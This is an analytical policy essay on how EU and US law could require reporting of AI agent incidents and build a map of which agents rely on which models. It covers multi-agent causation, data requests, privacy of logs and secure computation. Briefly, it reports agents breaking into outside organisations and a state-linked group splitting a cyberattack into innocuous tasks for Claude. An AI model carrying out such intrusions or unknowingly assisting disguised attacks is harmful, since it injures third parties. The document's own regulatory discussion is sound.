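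Authorities will have to wait for most of this. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Under the amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026), systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. S could launch a recruitment agent in November 2027 and sell the same design to private firms for years without these duties applying. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it is unclear whether adding one tool would count as a significant change.

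### An incident with no single cause

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not this article, so it probably has little to apply to until December 2027.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* explains that the deployer must monitor the system and pass information about a serious incident to the provider.

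The draft guidance counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This test works well for one faulty system but badly for several that interact. Suppose ten high-risk agents from ten suppliers help to balance an electricity network, which fails if six or more of them cut supply at once. The agents react to one another, all ten cut supply, and the outage seriously injures someone. If any one agent had behaved correctly, the other nine would still have caused the failure. Each provider could therefore argue that its own agent was not a cause and that it had nothing to report.

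An authority could reply that the draft refers to harm "in its concrete form", and that with nine agents instead of ten, the outage might have started later or affected fewer streets. But a provider that sees only its own agent's logs may not know that the other nine were involved.

Conversely, when two agents are both necessary for the harm, both providers must report it, and without a shared code the authorities may count two incidents. The reports can also go to different places. A company that builds an agent on its own model usually reports to the Commission's AI Office, which forwards the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Other providers report to the country where the incident occurred. If one provider is based in Ireland, reports of the same incident in Spain could end up with authorities in both countries.

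In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the draft guidance for assuming that each incident is caused by one system and one occurrence. They describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. They also cite a cyberattack in which a state-linked group gave Claude the work as separate tasks that each looked harmless. They want the guidance to recognise that interaction between systems can cause unexpected behaviour, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents.

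Their criticism of the causation test is persuasive, although the draft covers indirect harm and doesn't explicitly exclude incidents with several causes. The guidance also quotes a broader OECD definition, which covers harm from "one or more AI systems". A rule based on contribution would suit the electricity example even better, because each provider would report if its agent had contributed to the outage, even if the outage would have happened anyway.

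### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must document these models and give information to authorities and to companies such as S that build on them. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for ignoring such a request at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

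The Commission used this power within a month. It sent one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday.

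It is also unclear whether companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Office's separate powers over AI systems, a company may decline a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. It must answer if the Office issues a formal decision. If "simple" meant the same thing in August, the first requests were voluntary.

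The requests followed incidents that summer in which agents broke into outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because it exempts some testing before a model reaches the market. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether that duty applied to OpenAI.

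None of the topics in these requests would reveal which deployers depend on a model. The Commission could probably ask M's developer how many business customers it has, since the Act treats a large number of them as one sign that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission would have more trouble justifying a demand for every customer's name, because it does not need a dependency map to check whether the developer follows the Act.

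Other powers come closer to mapping. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, national authorities can ask companies about a product's supply chain and distribution network, where this is relevant to compliance. The AI Act lets them ask deployers of AI systems as well. The AI Office has similar powers over agents when the same company built the agent and its model, and it can order that company to preserve data for an investigation. But if one company builds an agent on another's model, a national authority supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model.

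The AI Office may use the information it collects about these systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work from AI regulators, but this does not give a central bank a general right to use the data to study financial stability.

### Federal powers in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but some of its older laws give authorities broader powers to ask questions.

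Financial regulators have the most direct access to suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal bank regulators can examine certain services that outside firms perform for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The bank must notify its regulator of such a service within 30 days. If the software firm in the earlier bank example provided a covered service, a US regulator could question it directly as well as through the bank.

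Congress created the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, after the 2008 crisis to collect data on risks to the financial system. The Office can require periodic reports from financial companies, subpoena data from them, and share what it collects with other financial regulators. Before issuing a subpoena, its director must find in writing that the Office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's main regulator. The Office could use these powers to ask banks which models their agents use, but the powers don't cover ordinary retailers or model developers.

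The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand information from far more companies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order most businesses, other than banks and common carriers such as airlines, to file "annual or special" reports or answer written questions. It does not have to suspect a company of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, which are part of any map of AI dependencies.

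Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more companies. It could avoid this requirement by sending an order to nine model developers instead of surveying 500 deployers. If each developer had 2,000 business customers, the nine responses could still describe 18,000 links. They would leave out open models that deployers run themselves and would not show what the customers used the developers' models for.

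### State laws and the White House accord

State laws on advanced AI mostly concern the companies that develop it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

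Neither law requires the retailer or its payment service to report anything, or requires a developer to disclose which deployers use its model. The thresholds would also exclude most failures of the kind discussed here. A model that misread refund dates for a month could annoy thousands of customers without causing a critical safety incident.

States can also obtain evidence through the courts. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. If the case proceeds, the state can request relevant documents from OpenAI and seek subpoenas for other companies. This power is limited to records relevant to the case that the companies have kept.

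The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no authority gains any of the four powers from it. The FTC could still act against a signatory that publicly promised to follow the accord and misled customers about doing so.

The main laws compare as follows:

| Law | Who must answer | Must they keep records? | Can an authority demand data in one case? | Can it require regular reports? |
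|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes | Only registration and serious incidents |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Yes | Yes | Only serious incidents, from the most powerful models |
| Office of Financial Research | Financial companies | No general duty | Yes | Yes |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) | Most businesses outside banking | No general duty | Yes | Yes |
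| California's frontier law | Developers of advanced models | Some safety documents | Not under this law | Risk summaries from the largest |

### Limits in American law

A US agency has only the powers Congress gave it, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The FTC could defend yearly questions about suppliers by pointing to the words "annual or special" in its statute. A permanent database of every call between agents would be harder to defend, because Congress has never clearly authorised one. Agencies must also give adequate reasons for their choices, and a court rejected the funding of the Consolidated Audit Trail because the reasons given for it were inadequate.

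Companies could also object that a demand for data is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The government's best reply is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for reports. The Court held that an agency may require information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court also upheld rules requiring banks to keep customer records and report large cash transactions.

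In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to police on request, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. The Court left the duty to keep registers in place. A law that required deployers to keep logs and let them contest each demand would therefore be fairly safe from a similar challenge.

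The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court thought the requirement forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. The government could reply that "our refund assistant runs on M" is an ordinary business fact. Courts have been more willing to let the government make companies disclose uncontroversial facts, particularly about their own products. A form that asked deployers whether their suppliers were dangerous would be easier to challenge in court.

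Courts can strike down a reporting requirement even when the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities name their major donors to the state. The state had collected the names from every charity but rarely used them to investigate fraud. That case concerned freedom of association, which a retailer's contract with a software firm hardly involves. Still, an authority would find it easier to defend asking for information it uses.

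### One refund and three companies

Suppose the retailer's assistant asks the payment service in Singapore to refund €80, and the money goes to the wrong customer. Could any authority make the retailer, supplier S and the payment service all report that call?

Ireland's AI regulators could ask the retailer and S whether the assistant tells customers that it is AI. They would have little basis for demanding the record of a refund, because the assistant is not high-risk. The Act does not cover the payment service. If the service used an AI agent whose output reached the EU, the Act could apply, but the assistant's request would still not be reportable.

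The Irish data protection authority could obtain more information, because the refund involves a customer's personal data. EU data protection law lets it demand information from companies that decide how to use personal data and from companies that process the data on their behalf. This power would usually cover the retailer and S. It could cover the payment service only if EU law applied to that company's handling of the data, and an order might be hard to enforce in Singapore.

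If the retailer and S were American, the FTC could order both to describe the refund. It could send the same order to the payment service if that company's business affected US commerce, but the order would be much easier to enforce if the company had an American office. Each order would cover only this case, and none would guarantee that anyone had kept the record.

No authority appears able to make all three companies report such calls regularly. DORA would require an EU bank to make a yearly entry in a register of suppliers, but not to report each call.

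A new law could avoid part of the problem by placing the duty on the retailer. It could let the retailer connect an agent to a payment service only if the service agreed by contract to keep a matching record and supply it on request. Federal agencies can already ask for software bills of materials by contract. A large payment company might refuse a small shop's terms, so the law would have to set standard ones. A free tool run by a volunteer would probably have no contract, so the retailer would have to keep the only record of the call or stop using the tool.

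## Protecting personal data, trade secrets and the map itself

An authority with the power to demand agent records could receive medical details, business secrets and access codes along with the dependencies it wanted. Suppose a patient in Ireland messages her clinic's booking agent about chest pains. The agent reads the cardiologist's diary, checks her insurance, books an appointment and texts her a confirmation. With invented details, the trace might include these fields:

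| Field | Example | Identifies a person? | Reveals a business secret? | Helps an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The clinic's LEI | Only if the clinic is one doctor | No | No |
| Task code | 88213 | Yes, through the clinic's files | No | No |
| Time | 6 October, 14:03:07 | Yes, combined with phone records | No | No |
| Patient's number | Her mobile number | Yes | No | Yes, for fraud |
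| Patient's message | "Chest pains since Sunday" | Yes, if kept with her number | No | Yes, for fraud |
| System prompt | "Offer private appointments first" | No | Yes | Yes, for tricking the agent |
| Model version | M-2026-08 | No | Yes | Yes, if it has a known flaw |
| Diary service | Server address and software version | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Insurer's reply | Policy number and agreed fee | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fraud |
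| Access token | A code that opens the diary | No | No | Yes, until it expires |

The log would still contain medical information if the patient's message were removed, because the call to the cardiologist's diary suggests a heart problem. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists unintended inference of sensitive data, such as health data, among the new risks of agents. The log should never contain the access token, because anyone who read the log could use the token to open the diary.

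### The smallest useful record

The clinic could report just the five fields suggested earlier for a dependency map:

| Organisation | Model version | Tool | Period | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's LEI | M-2026-08 | Diary service | October 2026 | 1,240 |
| The clinic's LEI | M-2026-08 | Insurance check | October 2026 | 610 |
| The clinic's LEI | M-2026-08 | Text message service | October 2026 | 1,180 |

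If the August version of M turns out to have a fault, the authority can find the clinic from any of these rows. It can also see that the clinic may be unable to confirm appointments if the text message service fails. It would still need the clinic's full trace to follow one patient's booking.

Even this record can reveal something about a patient when a count is very small. If the clinic reported one call to a fertility laboratory in October, a colleague who knew that a patient had visited that month might guess why. The clinic could report rarely used tools once a year and give any count below ten as "fewer than ten". The link would stay on the map, and the authority would lose little by not knowing the exact count.

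### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply directly to such records. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation allows it to use only the personal data necessary for its purpose. The patient gave her number so that the clinic could arrange an appointment. A law could require the clinic to report its dependencies, but her number would not be necessary, because the map would be identical without it.

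Agents make both principles harder to follow. IAPP's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* explains that an agent routinely combines customer records, transaction logs and earlier conversations to complete one task. The ICO warns that deployers may state an agent's purpose too broadly to allow open-ended tasks. Turkey's regulator has raised a similar concern about agents that reuse data from one task in another, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*.

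The most detailed advice on logs is in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. The AEPD recommends applying minimisation to each step of a task as well as to the whole. For example, an agent needs the recipient's name to send an email but not to check its grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it. By the same reasoning, the clinic's diary service needs to know the doctor and the time but not that the patient has chest pains.

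The AEPD also wants organisations to keep detailed logs of the information an agent processes, the sources it consults and the services it uses. To reconcile this with minimisation when several activities share a component such as a model, the AEPD suggests that the component record only the origin and type of each request. The deployer would record the content separately for each activity, replace names with codes and delete the records by a fixed date. The component's log would then contain almost exactly the information needed for a dependency map.

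The advice has limited legal force. The AEPD calls its document an introductory study, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO's January 2026 report is explicitly not guidance.

### Why a hashed telephone number can still identify someone

A clinic might try to anonymise its logs by replacing each telephone number with a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier. Nobody can calculate the number directly from its hash, but it is easy to hash every possible number and see which result matches the log. If eight digits of a mobile number can vary, there are 100 million possibilities, and a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

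Hashed names are vulnerable too, because an attacker can hash every name in a staff directory or electoral roll and look for matches. A hash of a long system prompt is safer because nobody can list all possible prompts, although anyone who already has a copy of the prompt can recognise its hash.

The clinic could add a secret key, as a registry of pairwise codes would, to stop outsiders from testing numbers. But the clinic could still work out whose number each code represented. Each patient would also have the same code in every record, so someone who identified a patient from one appointment could find all the others. The AEPD recommends one-time tokens for exchanges between an agent's components and with outside services. These tokens prevent this tracking but make the records harder to join.

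Under the GDPR, replacing a name with a code usually produces "pseudonymised" rather than anonymous data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that such data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An authority that received plain hashes of telephone numbers could hardly rely on this ruling, because it could hash every possible number and look for matches in seconds.

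EU data protection rules may still change. Europrivacy reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was still working on its anonymisation guidelines in April 2026. The Board had also commented on proposed changes to the GDPR, according to its *115th Plenary meeting* (2026).

### How a rare combination of tools can identify a firm

Firms have their own reasons to keep dependency data private. A competitor could use the clinic's monthly counts to estimate how many patients it treats, and a supplier's rivals could use its customer list to approach those customers. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, argue that forcing financial firms to publish such information would discourage innovation, because they often protect their methods through secrecy instead of patents.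 Some of these objections deserve less weight than others. A supplier that advertises its agent as running on M cannot reasonably call that link a secret.

Removing firms' names may not be enough to hide them. Suppose an authority publishes the tools and model used by each of 1,000 clinics, without names. One clinic in five uses payment service P, one in ten uses laboratory L, and one in twenty uses translation service T. If clinics choose these services independently, the number that use all three is about:

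1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1

A clinic's website may tell patients that it uses three particular services. Anyone who finds that combination in the published records can read the rest of the row, including the model the clinic uses and any tools it has not made public. The authority could avoid this by publishing a separate total for each service, but then nobody could see which services clinics use together.

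### What an attacker could do with a central map

An attacker could use a dependency map to choose targets. Suppose 1,000 clinics each rely on one of 50 little-known scheduling services, and 600 of them use the same one. An attacker who chose a service at random would disrupt 20 clinics on average. With the map, the attacker could choose the most widely used service and disrupt 600 clinics, 30 times as many, with the same effort.

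Governments have lost valuable data from central systems before. In 2016 a hacker broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the SEC. The SEC (2019) alleges that he took unpublished earnings results and that traders made at least $4.1 million by using them before at least 157 announcements. The results were in test files, which companies could submit in advance to check that EDGAR would accept their filings. The tests did not require real results, so companies could have prevented much of the harm by entering invented ones. An authority that collects dependency reports should require invented data in test submissions.

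ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Chief Clayton Reveals Cyber Breach in EDGAR System* (2017) reports that the public learned of the intrusion only in September 2017, and that one of the SEC's commissioners had been told only recently. The SEC first said it believed the hacker had not accessed personal data, then corrected this, according to Law360's *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach*. Firms that have to file sensitive data would have good reason to ask for a deadline for the authority to tell them about a breach.

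In January 2024, an intruder broke into a US government system that held information closer to a dependency map. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says the system held records of chemical plants' stocks, weaknesses and security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA still notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people.

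The chemical case also shows two difficulties with deciding what data to keep. The system still held plants' submissions, although the programme that required them had lapsed in July 2023. CISA had never collected contact details for the people whose names plants had submitted for terrorism checks. This protected their addresses but made it harder to tell them about the breach, because CISA had to ask the plants to warn them.

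In The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise*, an unnamed source said hackers had compromised a second system, which held information on how parts of US infrastructure depend on one another. CISA would not confirm this. If the source was right, attackers have already reached a government map of dependencies, though there is no public evidence that they copied it.

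The usual reply to the objection that a map would help attackers is that they can already find many dependencies in public documentation and code. An attacker also needs only one good target, while people planning for outages need to know about all of them. This reply is strong for the largest AI companies, because it is widely known that many agents rely on their models. It is weaker for a scheduling service used by 600 clinics, which an attacker might never have noticed. The map is most useful to both attackers and planners when it shows a dependency that nobody knew about, so the security risk justifies strict protection but is not enough reason to leave the authority without a map.

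### Four ways to protect the data

The main remedies protect against different people:

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep the records and answer queries | The whole map, from a thief who breaks into the authority | Slower answers, and some records may be missing |
| Access by role | Most of the map, from a dishonest employee or a stolen password | Administration, and delays when someone needs wider access |
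| Delayed or rounded totals | Firms' recent decisions, from competitors and the public | Less timely and less precise figures |
| Secure computation | Each firm's figures, even from the authority | Only the agreed result, with no way to trace a firm |

Leaving records with firms spreads the risk of theft but does not necessarily reduce the number of records stolen. If each of 1,000 firms has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, about 20 will be breached, and each thief will get one firm's records. A central database with the same 2% risk would on average lose all 1,000 firms' records once every 50 years. The expected number of stolen records is the same, but a thief with all of them can draw the map. Small firms may also protect their records less well than an authority would.

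If access depended on role, staff handling an outage could enter a component's name and get a list of contacts. Statisticians could see totals without names, and investigators could obtain traces for a particular incident. Hadfield and colleagues similarly want clear rules about who may use agents' identity data and for what purpose. A daily limit on searches would also help, because an employee could otherwise reconstruct the map quickly by looking up every component. At 20 searches a day, looking up 5,000 components would take 250 days, which gives the authority time to notice.

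Rounding makes it harder to work out which firms use a model by comparing successive publications. Suppose the number of agents on M rises from 41 in March to 42 in April, and a clinic has announced that it started using its first agent in April. If nothing else has changed, readers can infer that the clinic uses M. Rounding to the nearest ten hides the increase, because both totals become 40. The protection is imperfect, since a rise from 44 to 45 would change the published figure from 40 to 50.

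Rounding usually changes measures of concentration very little. If 412 agents run on M and 188 on N, the concentration index is 0.57 both before and after the counts are rounded to 410 and 190. Delaying publication also does little harm to yearly statistics. The authority could use current figures itself during an outage and publish them three months later.

### Adding up three secret numbers

Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own figures. Abbe and colleagues proposed it for measuring risks across financial firms. Their simplest method could also count the agents that depend on M.

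Suppose suppliers A, B and C run 120, 45 and 235 agents on M and do not want to tell anyone these figures. They agree to use a scale that works like a clock with 1,000 positions, from 0 to 999. One step past 999 returns to 0, and one step below 0 returns to 999. They then follow three steps:

1. Each firm privately sends a different random number from 0 to 999 to each of the others.
2. Each firm takes its secret count, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts those it sent and publishes the result.
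3. Anyone can add the three published results.

| Firm | Secret count | Numbers received | Numbers sent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 640 and 402 | 310 to B, 725 to C | 127 |
| B | 45 | 310 and 951 | 640 to A, 88 to C | 578 |
| C | 235 | 725 and 88 | 402 to A, 951 to B | 695 |

C's calculation gives −305, which is 695 on the scale. The published results add up to 1,400, which is 400 on the scale. This is the correct total because each random number is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel out. The published numbers look random, and readers can learn only their sum from them. The scale has to be larger than any possible total, or the total would wrap round too.

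If the suppliers repeat the calculation for model N and get 100, anyone can calculate the concentration index:

(400 ÷ 500)² + (100 ÷ 500)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

Abbe and colleagues illustrated the method with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. These figures were already public, so the example shows how the arithmetic works but not that banks would agree to use the method on secret data. Abbe and colleagues write that the method would be extremely fast even with several thousand participants.

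The secrecy guarantee assumes that firms follow the steps and do not collude. If B and C told each other their counts, they could subtract 45 and 235 from 400 and learn that A has 120 agents. With only two firms, each would learn the other's count as soon as it saw the total. The basic method also fails if a firm drops out halfway. Without C's result, the other two results add up to 705, which is meaningless because C's random numbers have not cancelled out.

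False figures are a bigger problem for an authority. If B entered 450 instead of 45, the total would be 805, and nobody could tell from the published numbers that it was wrong. Abbe and colleagues accept that regulators would still need inspections and penalties, but argue that firms would have little reason to lie because their figures stay private. This is too optimistic for concentration among AI models, because a supplier that depends on M might understate its count, even though nobody would see it, if a high total could lead to new rules for M.

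A second method in the same paper could answer a question that totals leave open. In the earlier example of ten agents, seven used M and five used a payment service, and the totals did not show how many used both. M's provider and the payment service could each write a private list of the ten agents in the same order, with 1 for a customer and 0 for any other agent:

- M: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0
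- Payment service: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0

Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives 3, the number of agents that use both M and the payment service. If both failed together, 7 + 5 − 3 = 9 agents would stop. Abbe and colleagues show how two parties can calculate this overlap without revealing their lists. However, both companies would need to use the same codes for the agents, which pairwise identifiers are designed to prevent.

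The authority would still need names to contact the deployers of those nine agents. It could keep the five-field records for this purpose, encrypt them, store the keys on a separate system and delete each record once it was too old to help in an outage.
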